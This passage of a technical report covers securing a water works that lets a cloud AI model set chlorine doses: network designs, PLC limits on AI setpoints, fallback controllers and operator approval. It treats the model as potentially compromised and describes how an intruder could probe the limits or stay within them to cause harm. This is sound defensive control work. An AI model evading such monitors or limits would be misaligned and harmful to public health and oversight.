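NCSC advises that every connection between the plant and outside networks should start from inside the plant. The edge gateway connects out to the provider's cloud, and the plant's firewall blocks all incoming connections. Internet scans then get no response from the plant, so this setting would have stopped the direct connections that attackers made to US water controllers in July. The design needs a firewall or modem that the owner can configure and AI software that can work with outbound connections only.

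An "outbound-only" design restricts which side can open a connection, but data can still flow both ways once the connection is open.

At the water works, the gateway opens an encrypted connection to the provider, usually on port 443, which secure websites also use. The firewall records that the gateway opened the connection and allows replies without a separate rule, a method called stateful filtering. The gateway keeps the connection open, and when the model calculates a new dose, the cloud service sends it back the same way and the gateway writes it to the PLC. An attacker who has taken over the provider's account can also send a dose of 2.0 mg/L over this connection, and the firewall will allow it because the gateway opened the connection.

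Microsoft's IoT Hub is an ordinary cloud service that devices connect to. Microsoft's *Understand and invoke direct methods from IoT Hub* explains how a program in the cloud can make a connected device carry out a function, such as a reboot, and report the result. Anyone with a certain permission on the hub can send the command. The device must contain the function, so a gateway whose software has no function for changing the dose will not carry out a command to change it.

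Microsoft's *Introducing IoT Hub device streams in public preview*, an older announcement, describes a tunnel for reaching factory machines behind a firewall. The machine and the remote technician each make an outbound connection to Microsoft's cloud, which passes traffic between them, so the factory does not have to open any inbound ports. The tunnel can carry Remote Desktop or SSH. Both ends must authenticate, and the tunnel leads to one machine instead of the whole network, which makes it safer than many VPNs. However, it also gives full remote control through a firewall whose rules appear to forbid it.

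The tunnel uses the same port as the machine's ordinary messages to the hub, so a firewall that does not decrypt the traffic cannot easily distinguish a chlorine reading from a remote desktop session. Decrypting it would help, but NCSC notes that the inspecting device then handles all the traffic unencrypted, so an intruder who took it over could read or alter the messages.

### Pushing data out

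CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend push-based transfer for AI, in which the plant sends selected readings or summaries to a staging area outside the control network and the model reads them there. The provider has no login to the plant, and the sending program accepts no instructions.

The gateway at the water works could push the flow, the residual and the current dose setpoint every five minutes and discard everything that came back except acknowledgements. An intruder in the cloud could then steal the readings or corrupt the model's advice but could not send the PLC a new dose setpoint.

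Because that protection depends on software, a flaw in the sending program, an update that adds a command function, or an installer's configuration mistake could make the link two-way again. NCSC suggests using a protocol such as UDP, which sends messages without expecting an answer, and blocking all return traffic at the firewall. The plant then cannot tell whether its readings arrived, so each message should carry a counter that lets the receiver detect gaps. The design mainly requires the staging server and time to set it up.

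### Hardware that works in one direction

A unidirectional gateway uses hardware, rather than settings, to let data travel in only one direction. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes one made by Waterfall as two circuit boards joined by an optical fibre. Only the board on the plant's side has a laser, and only the board on the outer side has a light detector, so no password or wrong setting can make light travel back.

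Most industrial protocols need messages in both directions, if only to start a session. The gateway's software handles this by running a normal two-way session on each side. Inside the plant, it reads values from the historian or an OPC UA server, and outside, it maintains a replica that the AI provider can query. *OPC UA MQTT through a data diode* (Loke) notes that outside clients can read the replica as usual, but nothing they write to it can reach the plant. *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026) also describes placing a diode between a safety system and the ordinary controls, so that operators can see the safety system's status without being able to change it.

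A unidirectional gateway's hardware blocks any reply to the plant, so a cloud model that receives data through it can learn from the readings, forecast and recommend, but cannot set the chlorine dose. Closed-loop control would need a model that runs inside the plant, or an operator who types in each recommendation.

NCSC advises against pairing an outward unidirectional gateway with an inward one to support a remote control loop if software on the plant's side is left to handle what arrives. This would let outside commands in again, and the software would have to cope with whatever an attacker sent. For exchanges that must run both ways, NCSC points to cross-domain solutions, which combine several layers of checks, some in hardware, for one specific data flow.

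A unidirectional gateway has no effect on the vendor's login, a technician's laptop or an infected USB stick. ASD's ACSC adds that a badly installed one can disrupt the plant, for example by dropping the handshakes a protocol needs. The owner pays for the hardware, the replica servers and specialist help.

A small plant that sends only three numbers every five minutes may have a cheaper option. If the PLC can send values without waiting for a reply, a serial cable with no receiving wire on the PLC's side does the same job, as long as nobody replaces it with a cable that has one.

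### Checking every request

Zero trust is an approach to access control that does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. The system checks the identity of the person or program making each request, the device it comes from, and what that identity is allowed to do. At the water works, the model could be allowed to read three values and write one. The vendor's technician, under a separate identity, could be allowed to load a PLC program only after a second login factor.

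CISA's guide advises against copying this approach directly from offices to plants, because many controllers cannot check identities and a check that fails at the wrong moment could stop a pump. The guide instead puts the checks where they can work, such as at the jump host or in a gateway in front of the old equipment. It also suggests setting permissions for individual values inside a PLC, and using separate login systems for office and plant so that a stolen office password does not work on the controls.

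For messages between machines, the guide ranks signing above encryption. If a certificate expires, a plant can still read messages that are only signed, but it may lose contact with its equipment if the messages are encrypted.

Zero trust limits how far an intruder can spread, but it can still allow a harmful request made under a valid identity. A thief using the provider's account acts under the model's identity, and so does the model itself when it has received false readings. Both can change the dose because the owner allowed that identity to change it.

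The approach takes years because it depends on replacing old equipment. CISA says an inventory tool covering the whole network may cost too much, and advises placing sensors at the most important points. Security products can also add new connections. Most software that monitors individual computers for intrusions relies on its vendor's cloud, so CISA recommends fetching its updates through a server in the DMZ.

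### A separate channel for monitoring

The designs above all take the model's data from the control system. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemical plants and similar industries, instead proposes sending data from sensors and field devices over a second channel. It says this design, the NAMUR Open Architecture, can be added to existing plants without affecting the automation.

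At the water works, an electrician could split the analyser's signal so that one copy goes to the PLC and the other to a separate monitoring device, which passes it to the provider. That device would have no cable to the PLC for an intruder to use. The second channel does not protect against a faulty or falsified analyser, because both copies would carry the same wrong value, and it adds equipment to maintain. Process Technology Online's *Reliable implementation of the NOA concept*, which promotes one supplier's hardware, says the side channel costs less than connecting the same signals to the main control system.

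NAMUR also defines a path for sending recommendations back to the plant, called Verification of Request. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the plant's side checks who is asking and whether they may ask, examines the request, translates it into the plant's own settings, accepts it, and checks the translation. The sender learns whether the request succeeded but nothing about how the plant is built. An outside model therefore never addresses a controller directly, and someone who steals its account learns no register addresses. Requests can still change the process, so the protection depends on the quality of those checks.

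### The water works redrawn for advice only

Suppose the owner wants the cloud model to recommend doses but not set them. The PLC sends flow, residual and dose setpoint through a unidirectional gateway to the edge gateway, which now sits outside the control network. The edge gateway forwards the data to the provider over an outbound-only connection. The recommended dose appears on a tablet that has no link to the plant, and an operator types it into SCADA. Showing the dose on the SCADA screen would be more convenient but would require a connection back into the control network.

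The vendor's technicians connect through a jump host in a small DMZ. The link from the jump host to the workstation stays off until an operator switches it on.

### The water works redrawn for write-back

If the model is to set the dose itself, the unidirectional gateway must be removed. The edge gateway gets its own zone, and a firewall lets it read three values from the PLC and write one. The edge gateway still makes only outbound connections, and only to the provider. The private APN has client isolation, and a separate router encrypts the traffic because ASD's ACSC advises against relying on encryption built into industrial devices. Only the jump host can reach the edge gateway's administration page.

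Both layouts keep the original six exposure points in some form and add the jump host.

| Exposure point | Advice only | Write-back |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's mobile link | An outage stops the advice | An outage stops the setpoints, and the PLC switches to local control |
| Cloud interface that accepts readings | False readings produce bad advice | False readings produce a bad dose |
| Cloud interface that issues setpoints | Issues recommendations to a tablet | Sets the dose, within any limits in the PLC |
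| Cloud console | Can replace the model that advises | Can replace the model that doses |
| Gateway's administration page | Can alter or stop the readings sent out | Can also write the dose setpoint |
| Jump host | Leads to the workstation while the link is on | Leads to the workstation while the link is on, and to the gateway's administration page |
| Login to the engineering workstation | Can change anything, but only through the jump host and during a session | The same |

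If the service only gives advice, an intruder who wants to change the dose without an operator's help has to get through the jump host to the workstation. If the service has write-back, six of the seven points can affect the dose directly, and the firewall cannot remove the write permission the service needs.

### Does existing zoning already cover embedded AI?

Some specialists think that plants need no new design for AI. Scott Reynolds, past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops the 62443 standards, told Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that companies following them "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones allow only the traffic an owner has listed, so the firewall blocks the AI inside a controller from communicating beyond its zone unless the owner has allowed it.

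This holds for AI that can run inside the device. A model in a PLC that detects a worn bearing needs no outside connection, and if its maker had secretly programmed it to send data back, the firewall would block the transfer. Reynolds also compares zones to zero trust. According to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* (2026), ISA published a paper in 2024 on reaching zero-trust goals through the same standards.

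Reynolds's argument is weaker for devices whose built-in AI needs the internet. The owner can keep the connection blocked and lose the feature, or add it to the list of permitted traffic, in which case the firewall rule that Reynolds relies on no longer protects the plant from that connection. The risk then depends on what the vendor's cloud can send back. If the device uses a cloud hub of the kind that Microsoft describes, a rule that permits its readings on port 443 may also permit commands and remote sessions.

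Reynolds could answer that the standards call for more than a firewall rule. IEC 62443-3-2, one part of the series, sets out how to assess the risk of each zone and conduit. An owner who did this properly would have to consider what the vendor can do through the connection, and might then choose a push-based design or a different product. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as following the standards. An owner who has assessed every conduit has probably dealt with the risk of AI that needs the cloud, while one who has only drawn the zones has not.

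Many plants have not reached that stage because their owners have no central list of the remote connections they would need to assess. Zoning also has no effect on mistakes made inside a zone. If a model running in the PLC mistakenly chooses a dose of 2.0 mg/L, no traffic crosses a zone boundary.

Two others whom Food Engineering interviewed, both from companies that sell to plants, were split along similar lines. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation said that AI does not fundamentally change how owners should manage security. Mike Carr of Xona Systems wanted AI tools isolated from production equipment, with a person approving any change they recommend.

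The same article cites an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for it. These figures fit the view that ordinary controls would be enough but don't establish it, because the article gives no figure for organisations without a breach, which may lack the controls nearly as often. The breaches also happened in business systems, not in plants.

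### Has segmentation contained real attacks?

SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* summarises the most direct evidence, Dragos's findings for 2025. Attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in flat, weakly separated networks, while similar intrusions in well-designed networks were slower, more noticeable and easier to manage. The summary attributes the difference to structure rather than tools or staffing, but it gives no number of cases and does not explain how Dragos separated these factors. Companies that design their networks well probably do other things well too, which could explain some of the difference. SANS also has a commercial interest because it sells training in this subject.

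Evidence from individual cases is mixed. ITPro's *Maryland water company investigating ransomware attack* describes an older attack on WSSC Water, in which criminals got into business systems and read internal files while the company kept supplying 1.8 million customers. Segmentation should produce this outcome, but the company removed the malware within hours, and the criminals may never have tried to reach the treatment plant.

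In the Polish attacks, the heat plant's own firewall held, but the mobile connection bypassed it. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers controlled the device that enforced the segmentation.

No one can say how often segmentation succeeds, because a plant whose firewall stops an intruder has no outage to report, and public databases of attacks with physical consequences exclude such incidents by definition. The Polish cases therefore do not indicate how many attacks similar barriers stopped elsewhere.

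### Planning to disconnect

When a boundary fails, the owner may have to cut connections quickly. NCSC describes three ways to do this, depending on how the network was built. A plant with an undivided network can only disconnect everything. A plant with separate, controlled routes can close just one, for example by revoking a hacked vendor's access, and leave the rest running. If hardware enforces a one-way flow, the plant can keep sending readings out while it closes every other connection.

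In the advice-only layout, the provider could keep monitoring the chlorine residual during an attack. With write-back, the gateway would have to be disconnected, and the PLC would switch to local control.

ASD's ACSC recommends planning to disconnect in stages, with a trigger for each. In its example, a fictional electricity company first cuts off remote access for staff working from home, then remote access from its own offices, then all links between office and plant. It then closes the less important links to other operators' control networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. A water works could manage with fewer stages, first switching off the jump host, then disconnecting the AI gateway, and then the office.

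Plants often discover hidden dependencies when they try to isolate vital systems. ASD's ACSC lists login servers, backups, time synchronisation and the service that translates names into network addresses. If the PLC at the water works discards setpoints that are too old, its clock could drift during weeks without synchronisation, and it might then reject good setpoints when the link returned. The agency advises testing the isolation of all vital systems, since a partial test can miss a dependency that several of them share. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan.

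Isolated equipment misses security updates, and staff move files by USB stick, which can carry malware. Isolation also does not undo changes an intruder has already made. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that the US planning scenario assumes attackers already have a foothold in the plant network. An altered PLC program would keep running after disconnection, so the owner also needs clean backups.

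Disconnecting affected systems limited the consequences of the July 2026 attacks on US water plants but did not prevent the intrusions, because the plants did so only after the attackers had locked operators out. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that staff isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) adds that utilities reported no harm to water quality.

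### What a small utility can afford

Published costs mostly come from large utilities. Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* reports that Jacobs won a $13.4 million contract to strengthen the control systems of a sanitation district serving 1.9 million people, or about $7 per resident. The example water works treats 8,640 cubic metres a day, enough for about 35,000 people at 250 litres each, so at $7 per resident it would spend roughly $240,000. A village of 2,000 would have $14,000 to spend, but its design work, firewall and jump host would cost nearly as much as a town's.

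Outside help is limited. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) cites experts who say funding is not keeping pace with the threat. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) supports a bill that would add cybersecurity to the Circuit Rider Program, which sends technical advisers to rural water systems.

NCSC calls its principles goals, not minimum requirements, and accepts that owners with few resources cannot do everything at once. It also warns that the cheapest measure may not be the most effective. The water works, though, could remove a lot of exposure cheaply by taking its equipment off public addresses, allowing only outbound connections, keeping the vendor's access switched off, and asking the mobile operator for client isolation. Most of this requires only changes to settings and phone calls.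 WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, encourages its members to map every connection into the plant, which takes staff time but little else.

A firewall between the gateway and the control network should come next, followed by a jump host. Several small utilities could share a jump host if someone reliable ran it, but an attacker who compromised it would then have a route into all of them.

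A plant that cannot pay for these protections can still use AI if it gives up write-back.

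## How can a plant check commands from a remote model before acting on them?

If the water works keeps write-back, the firewall has to let the model's setpoints through, including any that an intruder sends from the provider's account. The PLC is then the last device that can stop a bad dose. The safest assumption is that an intruder already controls the model, the provider's cloud and the edge gateway. Checks on those machines can still catch mistakes, but an intruder could switch them off, so the plant needs its own checks in the PLC or beside it.

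Michael Hoffman, who wrote SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), suggests treating the model much like an operator. Control systems already check the numbers operators type against the equipment's specifications, and Help Net Security reports that Hoffman wants them to check AI-generated setpoints the same way. He also recommends extra checks between the AI and the controller that would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to sign off on safety-related changes.

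### Identity, range and speed

The PLC, or a firewall in front of an old one, should first check who sent the request and whether it is recent. This blocks outsiders, such as another customer's gateway on the same private APN, but not an attacker using the provider's account. Limiting how many programs can write to the control system also helps. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel air conditioning in which only one program connects to the building's control system, and it writes only to units that a register lists as live.

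Suppose an attacker with stolen but valid credentials orders a chlorine dose of 20 mg/L. Without further checks, the PLC runs the pump at 2,000 milligrams per second. The chlorine residual follows the curve 19.5 − 18.5 × e^−t, with t in hours, and reaches 4 mg/L after about 11 minutes. That is the US limit for chlorine in drinking water, but regulators apply it to a yearly average, so a short spike would not by itself break the rule.

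A check against the equipment's limits would pass this order if the pump were large enough. A smaller pump that delivers at most 300 milligrams per second can't exceed 3 mg/L at the normal flow, but it could reach 6 mg/L if the flow fell to 50 litres per second at night. The PLC therefore needs limits on the dose in the water as well as on the pump's output. The owner might, for example, permit doses from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L.

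The owner also has to decide what the PLC does with a command outside that range. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a study of AI for data-centre cooling, describes replacing an unsafe action with the closest permitted one. At the water works this would reduce a command for 20 to 2.5, so the intruder would still get the highest dose the plant allows. Refusing the command would keep the dose at 1.5 and warn the operators, but a legitimate command for 2.6 during a storm would also be refused. A reasonable compromise is to trim small excesses and refuse large ones with an alarm.

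An intruder who learns the allowed range will order its maximum, 2.5 mg/L. If the PLC changes the dose by at most 0.1 mg/L every 10 minutes, the dose takes 100 minutes to reach that level. The residual is then about 1.5 mg/L, and it cannot exceed 2.0 mg/L as long as the water consumes 0.5 mg/L. The 1.2 mg/L alarm sounds after about an hour, while the residual is still rising slowly. Without the checks, operators would have only ten minutes between that alarm and a residual of 4 mg/L.

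The rate limit also slows legitimate commands. If a storm suddenly raises the water's consumption to 1.5 mg/L and the model immediately commands a dose of 2.5 mg/L, the residual still falls to about 0.56 mg/L over the next hour before recovering, just above the plant's 0.5 mg/L minimum. With a limit half as fast, it would fall to about 0.40 mg/L. The owner must therefore base the limit on the fastest change in the river that the plant has to follow.

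The PLC should measure each change from the current dose. In the hotel system, a cooling valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the last executed command, whatever its source. The valve therefore can't jump when control passes between the old controls and the model.

### A range that moves with the water

A chlorine dose of 1.0 mg/L is within the permitted range and leaves a residual of 0.5 mg/L in ordinary water. If an intruder has lowered the dose to 1.0 mg/L and a storm then raises the water's chlorine consumption to 1.5 mg/L, the residual falls to zero in about 42 minutes, even though every command passed the checks.

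Raising the minimum dose would not solve this. A minimum of 2.1 mg/L would keep some chlorine in the water during the storm, but on an ordinary day it would push the residual towards 1.6, well past the alarm limit. The PLC needs to know how much chlorine the water is consuming, and it can calculate this from its own readings. In a well-mixed tank with time constant T, the residual r changes according to

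T × dr/dt = dose − consumption − r

and rearranging gives

consumption = dose − r − T × dr/dt

Thirty minutes into the storm, with the dose still at 1.5 mg/L, the residual is 0.61 mg/L and falling by 0.61 mg/L an hour. The formula gives 1.5 − 0.61 + 0.61 = 1.5 mg/L, which is correct. Leaving out the fall, as the operator did in the manual-dosing example, gives only 0.89 mg/L.

The PLC can then accept a dose only if the dose minus the consumption is between, say, 0.6 and 1.2 mg/L. This allows doses from 1.1 to 1.7 mg/L in ordinary water and from 2.1 to 2.5 mg/L in the storm, with the upper limit in the storm set by the fixed range.

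| Order | Fixed range and rate limit only | With the check on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg/L | Refused | Refused |
| 2.5 mg/L, ordinary water | Allowed; residual rises towards 2.0 | Refused |
| 1.0 mg/L, ordinary water | Allowed; residual falls towards 0.5 | Refused |
| 1.0 mg/L, storm | Allowed; residual falls to zero | Refused |
| 2.5 mg/L, storm | Allowed; residual returns towards 1.0 | Allowed |
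| 1.15 mg/L, ordinary water | Allowed; residual settles at 0.65 | Allowed |

The PLC should apply this test to the model's target dose, then move the pump towards that dose at the permitted rate. If it tested each small step instead, it would reject the first step of the storm response, from 1.5 to 1.6, because 1.6 is still too low.

An error of 0.02 mg/L in each of two readings taken ten minutes apart can shift the estimate by about a quarter of a milligram per litre. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the effect of noise but delay the response to a storm. The check also depends on the analyser, so a falsified reading would give a wrong result unless the PLC has a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

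### What a person should approve

A model that sends a setpoint every five minutes sends 288 a day, too many for a person to examine. Hoffman asks for a person's approval only for safety-related changes. At the water works, these changes could be doses outside the usual range of, say, 1.3 to 1.8 mg/L. The tank responds over hours, so an operator usually has time to test the water by hand before deciding whether to approve the change.

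The approval screen should show the value waiting in the PLC. If it showed the provider's description of the request instead, an intruder could make the screen show 1.6 while sending 2.4 to the PLC.

Operators should also approve requests through a login on the plant's own system. According to Help Net Security, site staff often approve field changes and after-hours access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS survey said they had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff. Cloning a voice also takes less recorded speech than it used to.

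### A shutdown the model cannot reach

Anyone who can rewrite the PLC's program can remove all these checks. Many PLCs have a physical key switch that can block program changes, and the owner should keep it set to do so. A safety instrumented system runs separately from the PLC, so it still works if someone has altered it.

A small water works may not have such a system but could install a simple version. A second chlorine analyser, wired to a relay and not connected to any network, could cut the pump's power if chlorine reached 3 mg/L. If every other check failed and the pump delivered 20 mg/L, the relay would stop it after about seven minutes.

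A high-chlorine shutdown is safe only if somebody responds to it, because the residual would fall from 3.0 to 0.5 mg/L in about 75 minutes once the pump stops. By then, the staff would have to dose by hand or stop the water leaving the tank.

The separation must also cover the computers used for maintenance. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used an engineering workstation to load malware, later named Triton, into the plant's safety controllers, whose key switches were set to allow new programs. Some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware.

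### Letting a simple controller take over

Checking a command doesn't protect against changes in the water after the PLC has accepted it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, therefore monitors the process as well as the commands.

A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly, and a switch that selects between them. Engineers work out the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still bring the process back to safety. While the process stays well inside that set, the system accepts any command from the complex controller. When the process nears the edge, the switch hands control to the simple one. The safety argument doesn't rely on the complex controller, so it holds even if that controller has a bug,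 has learned something wrong or is under an intruder's control.

At the water works, the cloud model is the complex controller and the PLC's local control is the simple one. The residual must not fall below 0.5 mg/L, so the PLC has to take over somewhat above that level. The worst case within the fixed limits is a dose of 1.0 while the water consumes 1.5. At a residual of 0.6, the chlorine is then falling by 1.1 mg/L an hour. If the PLC needs five minutes to detect the fall and raise the dose, the residual will drop to 0.51, and local control can bring it back up from there. If the PLC needs 15 minutes, it has to take over at about 0.8, which leaves the model a narrower range of residuals to operate in.

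Local control must be exempt from the model's rate limit because it has to correct the dose quickly. An operator should decide when to return control to the model, as after an outage. If the PLC returned control automatically, an intruder could make the plant switch repeatedly between local control and the model.

Simplex originally protected against software faults, so one computer could run both controllers. To protect against intruders as well, a plant should put the simple controller and the switch on separate hardware. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar arrangement, in which owners define performance and safety thresholds for going back to control without AI. The simple controller must also be trustworthy, and a review of cloud-based control by Ali and colleagues lists the certification of fallback controllers among the unsolved research problems.

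### Requests instead of commands

NAMUR's Verification of Request, the path by which outside software can recommend changes to a plant, runs several of these checks in a fixed order. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) built a prototype around a water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor.

In the prototype, the outside program can make only two requests, to open or close the tank's water supply. A verification server checks the program's identity and whether it is allowed to make the request. Under NAMUR's scheme, a sender that fails authentication gets no reply, and the server tests each request against true-or-false rules written by the plant's owner.

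The servers then translate "close the supply" into a change to one valve. They also check whether the plant is ready, which may depend on whether the necessary staff are present, and whether the change makes sense at that moment. In the prototype, a server reads the water level and refuses to close the inlet if the tank is less than halfway between its minimum and maximum levels. The same request from the same sender can therefore succeed at one time and fail at another, just as the water works would accept a dose of 2.5 mg/L only during a storm.

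Limiting the model to a few commands is useful in itself. If the dosing model's only commands were to raise the dose by 0.1, lower it by 0.1 or leave it unchanged, an intruder would have no way to request 20 mg/L.

Industry has been slow to adopt the full loop. In its 2019 post *Verification of Request*, Yokogawa described three trade-fair demonstrations that sent results back to the control system through such a checkpoint, and said nobody had yet put a complete version into commercial use. In all three, the results appeared as guidance on the operators' screens, based on data from a valve, a flow meter or a pH sensor. NAMUR has since published its detailed recommendation, according to Valve World Expo, but that doesn't show how many plants follow it.

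### Google's data centres in 2018

A well-known early case of a cloud model controlling physical equipment is the data centre cooling system that Google and its AI company DeepMind announced in August 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, the model received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would save the most energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked these actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

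The system had eight safety mechanisms, including the double check, continuous monitoring, an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI broke a constraint, a smooth transfer during that switch, and conventional rules as a backup. Operators could leave AI control at any time. The model also estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence.

An intruder who had taken over the cloud model could have skipped the confidence estimate and the first round of checks, because both came before the instructions left the cloud. The local check, the backup rules and the operators' override would have remained. Gamble and Gao also say that the team confined the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. That range would have limited an intruder too, provided that the local system enforced it.

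By the company's own figures, savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised an earlier Google claim of a 40% cut because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against calling the system reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) without a public primary source that establishes it. Neither criticism affects the design of the checks, but Gamble and Gao don't list the constraints or report how often the local system rejected an action.

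### What newer systems do

The same survey describes live trials of AI cooling in two commercial buildings, reported in 2022. The controller kept a safety margin around its predictions and switched back to the building's existing controls when it could not find a safe action. The margin protected the building only if the prediction model was right, so it would not have protected against someone who had replaced the model.

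The data-centre company Equinix uses AI to adjust the temperature and humidity of its cooling air. According to Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, a gateway translates every recommendation for the local systems and blocks any that would take the site outside safe limits. No technician has to approve the changes. Benitez does not say whether the gateway runs at the data centre or in a cloud. If it ran in the same place as the model, an intruder who took over the model might be able to reach the gateway too.

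The Equinix gateway also reports each rejection to the model so that the model learns to avoid similar recommendations. An intruder could use those refusals to work out the limits. At the water works, eight well-chosen commands between 1.5 and 20 mg/L would locate the upper limit to within 0.1 mg/L. Keeping the limits secret is therefore weak protection, and the PLC should raise an alarm the first time it refuses a command far outside them.

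The hotel system has the most detailed published safety layer of the recent examples. It limits how fast valves move, makes each valve hold its position for a while, and ignores very small changes. Learning cannot change these rules. The system automatically takes control away from the model if the model's measured violation rate reaches 60%, a limit that might be tolerable for room temperatures but would be far too loose for drinking water. The controller has not yet moved a valve. It is still running in shadow mode on 104 units, so the system logs its decisions without carrying them out.

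Shadow mode would also help the water works set its limits. Over a wet season, staff could count how often the uncompromised model would have commanded a dose above 2.5 mg/L or a faster change than the PLC allows. If that happened every week, the limits would be too tight.

A plant can test a command in a simulation before acting on it. This can catch a harmful command that lies within the normal range, as long as the simulation is accurate and runs on a computer that the intruder doesn't control. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a water treatment system from a South Korean government research institute in which seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour. The system tests each prediction in a simulated treatment plant before applying it. During a 12-week official test in real conditions, the plant used 6.88% fewer chemicals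 and the water stayed clear.

Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes the closest real match to the example plant. K-water, the national water company, has introduced AI at 43 plants. Its models recalculate every one to five minutes and set valve openings and chemical doses, including chlorine. The company says operators needed more than 30 minutes to respond to sudden changes in the water. At its Hwaseong plant, which has about 30 times the capacity of the example plant, people are minimally involved in chemical dosing, according to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. Shin promises "zero human error" but doesn't describe any limits on what the models may order. The plants may well have such limits, since ordinary control systems usually do.

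### Harm that stays within the limits

A patient intruder can avoid every check described so far. At the water works, the intruder could order a chlorine dose of 1.15 mg/L in ordinary water and hold the residual at 0.65 mg/L for months. No single order would look wrong, but chlorine keeps breaking down in the pipes, so homes at the far end of the network might receive water with almost none.

The owner can catch this because the model is supposed to keep the residual at a known target of 1.0 mg/L. The PLC can calculate a daily average and raise an alarm if it differs from the target by more than 0.1 mg/L for several days in a row. Requiring several days avoids an alarm when a storm disrupts the residual for only one day.

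A model that saves energy has no such target, because the owner wants it to find settings nobody has tried. The hotel project therefore uses a separate statistical model to estimate how much energy the building would have used under its old controls. This second model learns only from days when the old controls were running and takes no input from the AI that moves the valves. In a test at another hotel, its estimate of total energy use over 46 days was within 0.07% of the real figure. Comparing the estimate with actual use would reveal a gradual increase in waste. However, the estimating model runs on the same on-site computer as the controller, so an intruder there might alter both.

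Settings that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Water engineers judge disinfection partly by the chlorine concentration multiplied by the time it has to act. At the water works, a residual of 1.0 mg/L and an average of 60 minutes in the tank give 60. Suppose a second model controls the flow and may double it to 200 litres per second, which would cut the time in the tank to 30 minutes. If the dosing model also halved the residual to 0.5 mg/L, the product would fall to 15, whereas either change alone would reduce it only to 30.

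The intruder who wrecked the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer combined settings in a similar way, holding open the valves of both the gas cooler and the receiver, according to Help Net Security. A range check on each valve might have allowed both positions, because a refrigeration valve may need to open wide in normal use. Rate limits on individual devices have the same weakness. In the hotel system, all 104 units could open their valves within an hour without any of them moving too fast, and together they might demand more cooling than the chillers can supply.

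To prevent this, the PLC could have a rule that refuses any pair of flow and dose settings that would bring the product of chlorine concentration and contact time below a minimum. NAMUR's scheme also helps because it treats a request for several changes as one package and rejects all of them if any one is impossible. Rules about combinations only cover those that engineers have thought of. A simulation of the whole plant can find others, but it has to represent the relevant physics, and a small utility is unlikely to have such a simulation.

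### Approval that becomes routine

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. By contrast, according to Pakala and Diedrich, NAMUR recommends that plants automate the acceptance of requests and avoid human involvement where they can.

Experience at Google supports part of NAMUR's case. From 2016 the AI only made recommendations, which data-centre operators reviewed as a safeguard and then carried out. Gamble and Gao report that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without that work.

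Operators who review a remote model's commands may stop checking them closely. Laboratory studies of automation bias, many of them in simulated cockpits, have found that people with an automated aid miss problems that people without one notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect the same problem in plants but offer no measurements, and an operator with hours to decide may catch more problems than a pilot with seconds.

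The two recommendations are compatible if people and software do different jobs. Software can check all 288 daily setpoints at the water works, and the operators can concentrate on the few that fall outside the usual range. Approving an unusual dose should take more than a click. If the operator has to enter a fresh chlorine reading from a handheld test before the PLC accepts the dose, the PLC gets information that the intruder does not control.

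The owner can also measure how well operator approval works. Staff could insert one false recommendation a week, with the PLC programmed to refuse it even if an operator approved it. If operators approved 10 of the 52 in a year, they would be catching about four in five. They would probably catch a smaller share in a real attack, because an intruder would try to make the commands look reasonable.

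## Which protections are legally required, and who answers for the connection?

An owner who gives a cloud model write access and sets no dose limits in the PLC may not be breaking any cybersecurity law. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT is voluntary. The IEC 62443 standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

Binding rules vary by country, industry and sometimes company size. Most regulate the plant's owner or the maker of a device. The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself, but its relevant duties have not taken effect yet.

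### Vendor access to the North American grid

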